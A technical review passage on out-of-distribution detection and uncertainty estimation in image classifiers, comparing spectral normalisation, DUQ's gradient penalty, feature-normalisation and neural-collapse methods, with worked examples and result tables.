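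If the constraints work as intended, strengthening them should improve the uncertainty estimates, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this by training networks on MNIST with different regularisation strengths and then rotating the test digits by up to 180 degrees. They calculated the correlation between regularisation strength and rAULC, which measures how well the uncertainty estimates rank mistakes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranking improved in exact proportion to regularisation strength.

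For DUQ, a larger penalty weight went with worse uncertainty (correlation −0.83). This correlation is strong and in the wrong direction, although Postels and colleagues summarise the results for distance-aware methods as showing no strong correlation.

The results for SNGP and DDU are harder to interpret because a smaller coefficient c means a stronger constraint. The reported correlations are 0.58 for SNGP and −0.30 for DDU, but the paper does not explain whether they were calculated using c or the strength of the constraint. If c was used, a stronger constraint went with worse uncertainty estimates for SNGP and slightly better ones for DDU. If strength was used, the reverse is true. The correlations have opposite signs in either case, so the experiment found no consistent benefit from stronger spectral normalisation.

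This is a limited test of the theory. The network was fully connected, with three hidden layers of 100 units and no mention of residual connections, so spectral normalisation could make the features smoother but not protect their sensitivity to changes in the input. Rotation also creates mistakes that no measure of uncertainty could be expected to catch, because a 6 turned upside down looks like an ordinary 9.

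Postels and colleagues also plotted how well the networks detected other datasets, and again found that the strength of either constraint had no clear effect. In the DUQ paper, a small penalty weight helped slightly on Fashion-MNIST and larger ones did harm. A correlation can miss this pattern because it measures only whether uncertainty steadily improves or worsens as the constraint gets stronger.

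### An experiment that would separate the effects

Liu and colleagues' comparison holds the network and the output layer fixed, but it tests the gradient penalty with only one output layer, and all its image networks have residual connections. A fuller experiment would combine four constraints (none, a one-sided penalty, a two-sided penalty and spectral normalisation) with three output layers (softmax, DUQ's kernels and a Gaussian process), each with and without residual connections. Ten runs of each combination would require training 240 networks, which is feasible on a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

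Both penalties would have to act on a quantity that all the networks share, such as a random projection of the features, with a correction for the noise in the estimate. Otherwise, changing the output layer would also change what the penalty measures. A separate comparison could test DUQ's original penalty on the sum of the kernels. Every constraint would need the same amount of tuning, without using the unfamiliar test datasets, and the length scales of the kernels and the Gaussian process would have to be retuned for each one. All the networks should be compared on the same uncertainty scores wherever the output layer allows it. Feature density, for example, can be measured in any of them.

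The results would distinguish between explanations that the existing experiments leave open. If spectral normalisation helps only in networks with residual connections, its benefit probably comes from preserving differences between inputs. If it helps equally without them, smoothness is the more likely reason. If the two-sided penalty helps with DUQ's kernels but not with softmax or a Gaussian process, it probably mainly corrects a problem that the kernels create.

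## Whether input distance is the right guide to uncertainty

Spectral normalisation and DUQ's gradient penalty both measure a change in the input by its Euclidean length. For an image, that is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. By this measure, two pictures of the same thing can be farther apart than pictures of different things. A network that preserved pixel distances could therefore assign high uncertainty to images with harmless changes and fail to do so for images with important ones.

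### A shift of one pixel and a change of digit

Suppose an image of the digit 1 is a vertical line 20 pixels tall, with ink pixels set to 1 and background pixels to 0. Shifting the line one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels off and 20 on, which moves the image a Euclidean distance of √40 ≈ 6.3. Adding a horizontal bar of eight pixels at the top turns the 1 into a 7 but moves the image only √8 ≈ 2.8. If the training data contained the original 1 and no 7s, uncertainty should rise for the 7 and stay low for the shifted 1, but pixel distance ranks them the other way round.

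Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give similar cases with real images. Changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, a move of at most √20 ≈ 4.5. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph moved the image by 19. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, random noise of that length changes each value in a 224 × 224 colour image by only about 0.05, which leaves the bird easy to recognise.

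A bi-Lipschitz constraint forces the wrong ranking only if it is very tight. The features of the shifted 1 must be at least 6.3L₁ from those of the original, and the features of the 7 can be at most 2.8L₂ away, so the shifted 1 has to end up farther away if L₂/L₁ is below about 2.2. The earlier example of ten residual blocks with L = 0.1 allows a ratio of 2.59/0.35 = 7.4, so training can put the 7 farther away. The coefficients that SNGP, DUE and DDU use on images are much looser than that, so they allow a sensible ranking but don't help produce one.

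### A metric suited to the data

Postels and colleagues object that the bi-Lipschitz condition depends on a fixed distance measure, which is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. A poor choice may cause the features to lose useful information or react too strongly to trivial changes.

Liu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They define distance awareness using a metric that reflects meaningful differences in the data. For sentences, they suggest comparing meaning instead of counting the words that differ. That count can be misleading because adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it.

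The definition allows for such a metric, but spectral normalisation controls the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues try to connect the two through the ratio ρ = d_X/d_S, where d_X is the meaningful distance between two inputs and d_S is the surface distance, such as pixel distance. If the features preserve surface distance within the limits L₁ and L₂, then

(L₁/ρ) d_X ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (L₂/ρ) d_X

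They conclude that a limit on surface distortion still gives a basic, though looser, guarantee for meaningful distance.

The digits show how loose it can be. Suppose the meaningful distance is 0.1 for the shift and 10 for the change to a 7. A network that preserved pixel distance exactly would multiply the first distance by 63 and the second by 0.28. If the shift had no effect on meaning, d_X would be zero and no finite upper constant would work. Liu and colleagues allow distances of zero, so their proposition needs a further condition. For one pair of constants to hold everywhere, ρ must also stay within fixed limits over all pairs of inputs.

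Spectral normalisation therefore does not provide the metric in the definition. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it applies the same limits in every direction and does not teach the network which changes matter. Data augmentation can teach some of this by showing the network altered copies of an image with the same label. In their experiments with networks trained on CIFAR-10, AugMix raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 0.902 to 0.927 with a Gaussian process output, and from 0.902 to 0.925 with SNGP. But for networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC stayed at 0.797 and 0.798. Augmentation teaches a network which changes it can ignore, but does not directly teach it which unseen categories are different.

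For tables of measurements, even the surface distance is arbitrary. Walker and colleagues point out that the columns differ in meaning, scale and distribution, which makes a natural metric hard to define. For example, a patient aged 50 who is 1.70 metres tall is 1 unit away from a patient of the same height aged 51, and 0.2 away from one of the same age who is 1.90 metres tall. Measuring height in centimetres increases the second distance to 20 and reverses the order. Standardising each column removes the dependence on units, but it assumes that one standard deviation matters equally in every column.

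No general method can supply a perfect metric. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify any new image by its nearest example. They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Similarly, if some distance always put unfamiliar inputs farther from the training data than familiar ones, a threshold on that distance would detect them perfectly. Anyone who asks for a "suitable" metric is therefore assuming that much of the problem is already solved.

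### A variable that may or may not matter

Choosing a metric means deciding which variables matter, and labels do not always provide enough information to decide. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' example with two Gaussian coordinates, the training labels depend only on x₁, and the test input (1, 1000) has an extreme value of x₂.

The label might reverse whenever x₂ exceeds 10, or x₂ might never affect it. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 10 with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, so a million training examples would almost certainly look the same in either case. No method can determine from those examples alone whether (1, 1000) should be flagged as uncertain.

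Each method must still assign an uncertainty to the test input. If the features are (x₁, x₂), the correlation between the test input and every training point is almost zero under the kernel exp(−d²/2), so a Gaussian process returns its full prior variance. If the only feature is x₁, it returns a low variance, as it would near the training data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues prefer the high variance because it agrees with a generative model, which estimates the distribution of the inputs themselves and would assign this one an extremely low probability. Their preference is sensible when a missed alarm is worse than a false one, but it is an assumption about the application and does not follow from the labels.

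A single distance also cannot show that two specific explanations fit the data equally well. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* lists this as a limitation of SNGP, DUQ and similar methods, which do not represent "multi-modal epistemic uncertainty". At (1, 1000), a distance can show that the input is unusual, but not that the label is reversed under one explanation and unchanged under the other.

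Learning the metric from the labels does not solve the problem. Recursive feature machines, a kernel method that Walker and colleagues study, measure the distance between two inputs x and z as

√((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z))

where M is the average of JᵀJ over the training inputs. For a classifier that uses only x₁, the Jacobian has no entry for x₂, so M gives that coordinate no weight. The learned distance between (1, 0) and (1, 1000) is then zero. This metric suits the classification task perfectly, and feature collapse is built into it.

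### Accuracy, useful invariance and sensitivity

Sensitivity to every variable can also hide the changes that matter. Suppose an input has 1,000 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, only one of which affects the label. The squared distance of a familiar input from the centre of the data averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. If the relevant coordinate takes the value 5, five standard deviations from its mean, the squared distance rises by only about 24 on average. That is about half a standard deviation, so a detector based on the full distance could not reliably distinguish the input from familiar ones. A detector based on the relevant coordinate alone could, because a value that extreme occurs in only about one in 1.7 million familiar inputs.

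Sensitivity to irrelevant changes can also reduce accuracy, so van Amersfoort and colleagues recommend building known invariances into the architecture. They give the example of convolutional networks, which suit images because an object's identity rarely depends on its position. But a feature extractor that ignored position completely would give the original 1 and the shifted 1 identical features. That would be correct, even though it would violate the lower bound of the bi-Lipschitz condition in pixel distance. Convolutional networks ignore position only approximately, so in practice designers must choose how much sensitivity to keep.

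Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that ordinary training leaves networks too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task and too invariant to many that are relevant. They attribute this partly to cross-entropy, the standard log loss for softmax classifiers, and propose an objective that encourages a network to take account of every feature related to the task. That objective can recover a second clue to the label that the network would otherwise ignore, but it would not help with x₂, which is unrelated to the label throughout the training data.

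### Shrinking the Jacobian for robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Penalties that shrink the Jacobian are a natural defence. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018), for example, pushed input gradients towards zero to make networks more robust and easier to interpret. Such penalties seem to conflict with DUQ, which is designed to keep a gradient away from zero.

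This defence is based on margins, the distances from inputs to the nearest decision boundary. Let m be the gap between the two largest logits at an input, and ‖J‖ the Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian there. If the Jacobian stays constant near the input, a step of length ε changes the gap between any two logits by at most √2 ‖J‖ε, so a step must be at least m/(√2 ‖J‖) long to change the predicted class.

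In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, the penalty reduced the Jacobian norm on MNIST from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy was 99.0% with the penalty and 98.9% without. If the logit gap stayed at 10, the guaranteed margin would grow from 0.21 to 6.4, but the gap tends to shrink with the Jacobian. Dividing every logit by 30 would reduce the norm thirtyfold without moving any decision boundary, so a small norm alone does not prove that a network is robust.

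Tests with altered images are better evidence. The penalty protected accuracy against random noise better than weight decay or dropout did. It also protected accuracy better than adversarial training did against two stronger attacks that search for a damaging change over many steps, one of which could change each pixel by up to 32/255. Adversarial training adds altered images to the training data, but it was a weak baseline here because it used a single-step attack that changed pixels by at most 0.01, or about 2.5/255. The penalty helped less on digits from a different source. It raised accuracy on scanned postal digits from 80.4% to 81.3%, while weight decay alone raised it to 83.3%.

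In *Likelihood Landscapes*, Lin, Mittapalli and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a close variant of the Jacobian penalty. These networks were about as robust as those trained with the original penalty, but less robust than those trained adversarially with a stronger, multi-step attack. Lin and colleagues suggest that such penalties flatten a network's response well in random directions but less well in the directions an attacker would choose.

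They also measured log Σ_k exp(z_k), where z_k are the logits, which they interpret as the log-likelihood the network assigns to an image, up to a constant. In an ordinary network, a small random change to a test image often made this value drop sharply, so a detector based on it could flag a familiar image as unfamiliar because of faint noise. Both adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty reduced the drop. Some flattening of this score close to the data is therefore useful for detection, provided that the score still changes over larger distances.

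### When robustness becomes excessive invariance

Too much flattening makes a classifier ignore changes that matter. For the drawing of a 1, no single radius in pixel distance guarantees robustness to the shift while still allowing the classifier to recognise the 7. A classifier that keeps its answer for every change shorter than 6.4 withstands the shift but also calls the 7 a 1. With a radius of only 2.5, it can recognise the 7 but has no guarantee against the shift.

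Tramèr and colleagues exploited this problem on MNIST by changing images enough to alter what people saw, then checking whether robust classifiers changed their labels too. One classifier was proven to keep its correct label on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Within that limit, its labels matched people's on 60% of the images when the changes were generated automatically, and on only 12% when they were designed manually. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the wrong behaviour, because people no longer gave many of the altered images their original labels. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) similarly reports that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to changes of this kind than undefended ones.

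This is close to feature collapse, since a meaningful change to the input does not change the output. But these experiments measured only the final classification. A robust classifier's features could still differ after the change, and a detector could then use them to detect it.

### Sensitive features and stable class scores

A network's features can be sensitive to changes in the input that leave its class scores the same. In the two-coordinate problem, suppose the features are (x₁, x₂) and the output layer computes a single score, x₁, whose sign determines the class. The feature Jacobian is the identity matrix, so both singular values are 1 and no direction collapses. The score's gradient is (1, 0), so changing x₂ alone cannot change the class. Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1000) leaves the score at 1 but moves the features by 1,000, which a Gaussian process or a density estimate can detect.

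The same separation is possible in larger networks. When an output layer turns 512 features into ten logits, the features can change along at least 502 independent directions without affecting the logits, but a density estimate like DDU's can use all 512 dimensions. SNGP's variance scales all the logits equally, so a large variance makes the prediction less confident without changing the predicted class.

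Consistent with this, Walker and colleagues (2026) prove that the classifier described earlier, whose Jacobian rows at a training input x are all multiples of x, is also the most robust there, given a nonzero Jacobian and a limit on the constant offsets in the scores. For example, with x = (3, 4), two classes and no offset, the decision boundary is 5 away from x if the two rows differ by (3, 4), but only 4 away if they differ by (0, 1). The most robust scores therefore respond to a single direction, but the theorem does not restrict the features before the output layer in this way.

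A further test of the idea, on tabular data, used a version of the recursive feature machine that encourages this alignment. Robustness improved modestly, with the share of correctly classified examples that an attack could change falling from 71.6% to 68.3%, but accuracy also fell, from 84.9% to 83.2%.

DUQ uses the same kernel values to predict the class and estimate uncertainty, and its penalty acts on their sum. Let q be the squared norm of that sum's gradient. DUQ's penalty (q − 1)² is smallest at q = 1, while a robustness penalty μq is smallest at q = 0. Adding the two puts the minimum at q = 1 − μ/2 for μ up to 2, and between 0 and 1 any change in q that reduces one penalty increases the other. Penalties on different quantities, such as the feature Jacobian and the Jacobian of the class scores, need not conflict.

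The predicted class in DUQ can still be stable. If the centroids are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the features are (x₁, x₂), increasing x₂ shrinks both kernel values by the same factor. The class stays the same while both values approach zero, as they should for an unfamiliar input. But the penalty does not require this arrangement, because a kernel sum that changes only with x₁ can satisfy it equally well.

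### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

An attacker may also want an unfamiliar input to look familiar. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that DUQ is an easy target because moving an image's features towards a centroid both raises the kernel value for that class and lowers the uncertainty. An attack on the prediction therefore needs no extra change to keep the uncertainty low. When they mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100 and attacked a DUQ network, even small changes quickly made its uncertainty less useful for deciding which images to reject.

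Larger changes did not completely destroy DUQ's performance, and Ledda and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images may be hard to move very close to a centroid. The attack settings could also explain this result. The experiments allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, but the attack on DUQ took ten steps of 0.001. If both figures use the same pixel scale, the steps add up to about 2.5/255, so the attack could not have reached the larger limits.

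Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) compared DUQ, DUE and SNGP directly in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, then altered unfamiliar images to increase each network's confidence in the class it already scored highest. The attack had access to the network's weights. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images each network rejected because its confidence was below 0.9. The column headings give the largest change allowed per pixel.

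| Method | SVHN, no attack | SVHN, 0.016 | SVHN, 0.063 | NotMNIST, no attack | NotMNIST, 0.1 | NotMNIST, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 100% | 72% | 4% | 98% | 78% | 40% |
| DUE | 95% | 81% | 82% | 69% | 1% | 0% |
| SNGP | 90% | 2% | 0% | 80% | 17% | 11% |

DUE was the most robust of the three on SVHN and the least robust on NotMNIST, so the results do not favour either type of constraint. The MNIST networks used LeNet-5, a small convolutional architecture without residual connections, so spectral normalisation could not provide a lower bound for them. DUE's resistance on SVHN may also be partly an artefact of the random sampling in its predictions, because the noise could have misdirected the attack.

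The figures for DUQ need particular care because Zeng and colleagues converted its outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest way to do this is to divide each kernel value by the sum of all the kernel values. An image with one kernel value of 0.01 and nine of 0.0001 is far from every centroid, yet this calculation would give it a confidence of 0.92. Some of the images that DUQ accepted under attack might therefore have had low kernel values.

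SNGP's result on SVHN suggests that its uncertainty did not track pixel distance. The attack changes each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by at most 0.016, which moves the image a Euclidean distance of at most 0.89. After rescaling as in DUQ's code, this is about 4.4, compared with about 80 between two random CIFAR-10 images. The attack therefore cannot bring an image more than about 4.4 closer to any training image, yet it reduced SNGP's rejection rate from 90% to 2%. If the score were based on pixel distance, the rejection rate could fall that much only if the score changed very steeply near the threshold or if most of the images' scores were already close to it.

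A feature extractor with a strong bi-Lipschitz guarantee would limit this kind of attack. Suppose an unfamiliar image is at a distance of 40 from the nearest training image, and the feature extractor never shrinks a distance below 0.35 of its original size. The image's features are then at least 14 from those of any training image. An attack of length 4.4 leaves the image at least 35.6 from every training image, so its features stay at least about 12.5 away. Keeping the features sensitive to input distance would therefore make the uncertainty estimate more robust, and the class scores could still be stable. However, the same guarantee would apply if the distance of 40 came from a harmless shift, as in the digit example, and the network would still be wrongly uncertain about the image.

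## Detecting unfamiliar inputs without constraining training

Neither constraint is necessary if an ordinary network already computes features that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, or if a simpler change to training produces them. Most of the methods described so far measure distance in the last layer before the output. Classification training pushes that layer hardest to discard information that isn't needed to predict the labels, and earlier layers may still contain that information.

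### Reading uncertainty from an earlier layer

Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, attach a new output layer to an intermediate layer of a trained classifier without retraining the original network. Choosing the intermediate layer is difficult because an early one responds to many differences unrelated to the classes, while a late one may have collapsed, giving unfamiliar inputs nearly the same features as familiar ones.

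They choose it with two measurements from research on neural collapse. This pattern develops late in training, when the network already classifies almost every training image correctly but the loss keeps falling. The features of each class move towards their mean, and the class means spread out until they are equally far apart. The output layer's weight vectors line up with these means, so the classifier chooses the class with the nearest mean.

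The first measurement is the share of the features' variance that lies within classes:

r = tr(Σ_W) / tr(Σ_T)

Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_T is the covariance around the overall mean, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose the features are single numbers, with one class at 0 and 4 and another at 6 and 10. The variance is 4 within classes and 13 in total, so r = 0.31. If training moves the first class to 1 and 3 and the second to 7 and 9, r falls to 0.10. Jimenez and Katzfuss treat a layer as collapsed when r is below 0.2. The second measurement is the accuracy of a classifier that picks the class with the nearest mean.

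The full procedure has four steps:

1. Compute r and the nearest-mean accuracy at every layer.
2. Among the layers with r above 0.2, choose the most accurate. If its r is very close to 0.2, combine it with the next layer.
3. Compress the chosen layer's output. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 this output has 131,072 values, too many for a full covariance matrix, so the method treats each channel separately and keeps only the main directions of variation.
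4. Fit one Gaussian per class to the compressed features, as DDU does, and train a new linear classifier on them.

In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with spectral normalisation, r stayed above 0.2 until the final layer. Without normalisation, r fell below 0.2 earlier, but some layers before that point were already about as accurate as the final one. This suggests that spectral normalisation moves the usable features to the end of the network, while Jimenez and Katzfuss take them from the earlier layers of a network trained without it.

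The evidence on detection is limited. Networks were trained on a mixture of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits and tested against Fashion-MNIST. A ResNet-18 reached an AUROC of 0.99 unmodified, with spectral normalisation and with an earlier layer, so the test was too easy to separate the three. For a VGG-16, which has no residual connections, using the earlier layer raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 1.00. This is a real gain for a network that spectral normalisation does not suit, but Fashion-MNIST images are very different from handwritten digits.

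Using prediction entropy to tell ambiguous digits from clear ones gave a less favourable result. The unmodified ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for the earlier layer and 0.84 with spectral normalisation.

The CIFAR-10 experiments measured only accuracy and calibration. The expected calibration error of a Wide ResNet fell from 0.023 to 0.005, while spectral normalisation left it at 0.022. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. The new linear classifier also accounts for uncertainty in its own weights, which may explain the better calibration just as well as the choice of layer does.

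### Neural collapse is not feature collapse

Neural collapse and feature collapse can each happen without the other. Neural collapse concerns how tightly the training images of each class cluster, while feature collapse concerns whether different inputs, especially unfamiliar ones, end up with the same features.

In van Amersfoort and colleagues' example with two Gaussian coordinates, the label is the sign of x₁. If a layer computes only x₁, the class means are at about −0.80 and 0.80, and r is 0.36. Classifying by the nearest mean gives the right label except where noise has flipped it. The layer passes both of Jimenez and Katzfuss's tests, but it gives the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) identical features.

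Conversely, a one-dimensional example shows that a detector can flag unfamiliar inputs even when neural collapse is complete. Suppose the two classes occupy the intervals from −1.1 to −0.9 and from 0.9 to 1.1, and the feature is constant on each interval and rises with slope 1 everywhere else. Within-class variance is zero, so collapse is complete. An input of 5 has a feature 3.9 away from that of the nearest class, so a detector would flag it easily.

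The measurement r is therefore only a proxy for sensitivity. It can show that a layer has squeezed the training data together, but not that the layer has kept the differences a detector will need. Jimenez and Katzfuss trained small residual networks on a version of the two-coordinate problem and found that the last feature layer still responded to changes in x₂ under a tight spectral limit, but only an earlier layer did under a looser one.

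### Whether tighter classes help or harm

Training a classifier to form tight classes leaves more empty feature space for unfamiliar inputs to fall into, but it may also pull those inputs into the classes. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with CenterLoss, a loss term that draws each image's features towards the centre of its class. Ray measured Mahalanobis distance in features from two depths, then fed it and two other scores into a small network that produced the final uncertainty. The table gives the average AUROC over SVHN, part of CIFAR-100 and pure noise.

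| Version | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CenterLoss, two depths | 93.4% | 0.937 |
| No CenterLoss, two depths | 93.1% | 0.948 |
| CenterLoss, last depth only | 93.5% | 0.927 |

Ray concludes that tightening the classes harms detection and that reading several layers helps. Both may be true, but each row comes from a single training run. The standard deviation over five runs of the first version was 0.0085, so two single runs would typically differ by about 0.012 by chance, and neither effect is larger than that.

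The comparison with other detectors is also uneven, because the final scoring network was trained on 5,000 SVHN images and the other detectors were trained on none. This probably mattered little, since a version trained only on noise averaged 0.938. The paper calls that result a decline and reports that the SVHN figure fell to 0.891, but its table lists 0.891 for CIFAR-100 and shows the SVHN figure rising from 0.916 to 0.922.

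Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, report the opposite pattern. Across the layers of a VGG17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, stronger neural collapse correlated with better detection (0.77) and with worse results when they reused the features to classify new datasets (−0.60). The layers also differ in depth, so these correlations do not isolate the effect of collapse. They propose using different layers for the two tasks. One loss term keeps the main feature extractor's output varied by pushing each feature vector away from its nearest neighbour, and a small added network then collapses the features for detection.

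*NECO* suggests that collapse might help detection because, during training, the features of unfamiliar inputs become more nearly perpendicular to those of familiar ones and so align poorly with every class mean. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* likewise uses the regular arrangement that collapse produces to detect unfamiliar inputs, instead of trying to prevent collapse.

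Part of the disagreement may come from which scores were used. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many detectors on convolutional networks and vision transformers. Scores based on class prototypes or decision boundaries did better when the features were more collapsed, while scores based on gradients or on the shape of the data did better when the features were less collapsed. They used eight measurements of neural collapse, taken on training data alone, to predict a shortlist of detectors that would suit a new network. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, the shortlist cut the average shortfall from the best available detector by 55% to 80%.

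### Normalising the length of the features

Dividing each feature vector by its length before the output layer is a much simpler change to training and takes one line of code. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied this to DDU. An earlier version, *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), tests it with and without DDU's other components. Each cell in the table gives the average AUROC for SVHN over 15 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 60 passes through the data.

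| Network | Ordinary features | Normalised features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.910 | 0.932 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.923 | 0.934 |
| DDU's activation and downsampling changes | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| Both | 0.912 | 0.938 |

Spectral normalisation raised the AUROC by 0.013 and 0.023 with ordinary features. With normalised features, it changed the AUROC by +0.002 and −0.006, which shows no clear benefit. This is some of the most direct evidence that a simpler method can replace spectral normalisation, although it covers one small network and one pair of datasets.

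Training was also much shorter. DDU's standard recipe takes 350 passes through the training data and gave a ResNet-18 an average AUROC of 0.915, with 0.877 for the worst of 15 networks. Sixty passes with normalised features gave 0.938 on average and 0.924 at worst, though accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.7%. On a ResNet-50, the shorter recipe's average AUROC was slightly lower against SVHN (0.945 compared with 0.955) but higher against CIFAR-100 (0.894 compared with 0.871).

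These results fit poorly with the bi-Lipschitz account of detection. Detection improved even though dividing by length removes differences in length and makes neural collapse far stronger. For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). In the network with all of DDU's components, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation fell from 2.69 to 0.17.

Haas and colleagues suggest that neural collapse partly explains the improvement. Over all of training, networks detected unfamiliar inputs better as their class means approached equal angles, with a correlation of −0.89 between AUROC and the remaining deviation from equal angles. But the correlation disappeared after pass 150, so it may mostly reflect both measures improving early in training.

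*Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (2023), a follow-up by the same three researchers, uses the length of the feature vector, which normalisation discards, as the uncertainty score. The output layer receives only the vector's direction, so the gradient of the loss is perpendicular to the vector, and a small gradient step makes the vector longer. For example, a vector of length 10 that moves 1 unit at right angles to itself grows to √101 ≈ 10.05. Training moves the features of common kinds of image most often, so their vectors should grow longest, and a short vector then suggests an unfamiliar input. Without normalisation, neural collapse tends to equalise the lengths and removes this signal.

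A ResNet-18 trained for 60 epochs reached an AUROC of 0.974 against SVHN and 0.887 against CIFAR-100. A ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs reached 0.986 and 0.904, respectively. Haas and colleagues do not claim this is the best available method, and their argument about common images is an intuition they do not prove.

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* reports that normalising the logits instead of the features leads to feature collapse, and adds a loss term based on distances between features to counteract this.

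### Preserving information instead of distance

An autoencoder has to keep enough information about its training inputs to rebuild them, and an invertible network keeps all the information about every input, but neither has to preserve distance. For example, the map (x₁, x₂) ↦ (x₁, 0.001x₂) is invertible, but it sends (1, 1000) to (1, 1), which is close to ordinary data. A detector that relies on distance would miss this input unless it rescaled the second feature by its spread.

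Reversible layers worked for DUQ on the two moons dataset but not on larger images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues took this as a sign that discarding dimensions, which reversible layers cannot do, is an important part of why image classifiers work.

Reconstruction can also be done after training, in feature space. Such a detector finds the main directions of variation in the training features, rebuilds each new feature vector from those directions alone and measures the reconstruction error. In the comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, these scores performed best on fine-tuned vision transformers. These detectors need no constraint on training, but they cannot detect a difference between inputs that the feature extractor has removed.

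Contrastive training teaches a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image and different features to other images. The supervised version also gives similar features to different images of the same class. *SupEuclid* (2023) trained fifteen ResNet-18 networks this way on CIFAR-10 and scored inputs by their Euclidean distance to the class means. The results were competitive with many detectors that are more elaborate, but the advantage did not carry over to datasets narrower than CIFAR-10, which contains animals, vehicles and varied backgrounds.

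### Classifiers trained on one kind of image

Many practical classifiers are trained on only one kind of image, or domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Features that distinguish a slide from a street sign don't help a network learn to sort tissue types, because every training image is a slide. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Domain Feature Collapse* that the most compressed features that still predict the labels carry no information about the domain. The proof assumes that domain and class features are independent and that training compresses the features as far as possible, whereas real networks compress them only partly.

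The tests separate images from other domains from unfamiliar classes within the same domain. They measure the false alarm rate, which is the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on colon tissue, softmax confidence had an average false alarm rate of 53% against other domains, although such images should be easy to tell apart from tissue. The abstract gives the 53% figure for handwritten digits, but the rate for digits alone was 38%.

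In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), the same group measured how many directions the features of a ResNet-50 effectively used. On six of eight single-domain datasets, this number was close to the number of classes, although the network has 2,048 features. But in 28 of 30 training splits of these six datasets, unfamiliar images still had larger components outside the main class directions than familiar images did. This may be why Mahalanobis distance, which gives extra weight to directions with little variance, had a false alarm rate of 25.6% over the eight datasets, compared with 52.7% for the energy score, which uses only the logits.

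Supervised contrastive training made the problem worse. It raised the false alarm rate against other domains from 25.6% to 32.0% for Mahalanobis distance and from 35.0% to 44.4% for nearest-neighbour distance.

### Large pretrained models and fine-tuning

Features from a model pretrained on varied images already contain the missing information. Yang and colleagues compared the features of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, before and after fine-tuning on each single-domain dataset. The table gives false alarm rates for Mahalanobis distance, averaged over the eight datasets.

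| Features | Other domains | New classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned with a teacher | 13.9% | 59.1% |

Fine-tuning raised the false alarm rate against other domains about twentyfold, so pretraining alone does not protect features from collapse. It also made new classes easier to detect, because frozen features hardly separate the classes of a narrow domain, but a false alarm rate of 68% is still poor. The 2025 experiments, which used nearest-neighbour distance, gave similar results. Fine-tuning raised the false alarm rate from 0.9% to 25.4% against other domains and lowered it from 79.7% to 61.9% against new classes.

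One solution is to use features from both the frozen model and the fine-tuned model. The domain filter in *Domain Feature Collapse* first compares an image with its nearest training images in the frozen model's feature space, using a threshold that lets 99% of the training images through. Images that pass go to a second detector, which uses the fine-tuned model. With nearest-neighbour distance as the second detector and DINOv2 as the classifier, the false alarm rate against other domains fell from 25.4% to 3.2%, while the rate for new classes rose from 61.9% to 65.2%. The method requires a second forward pass through a separate network.

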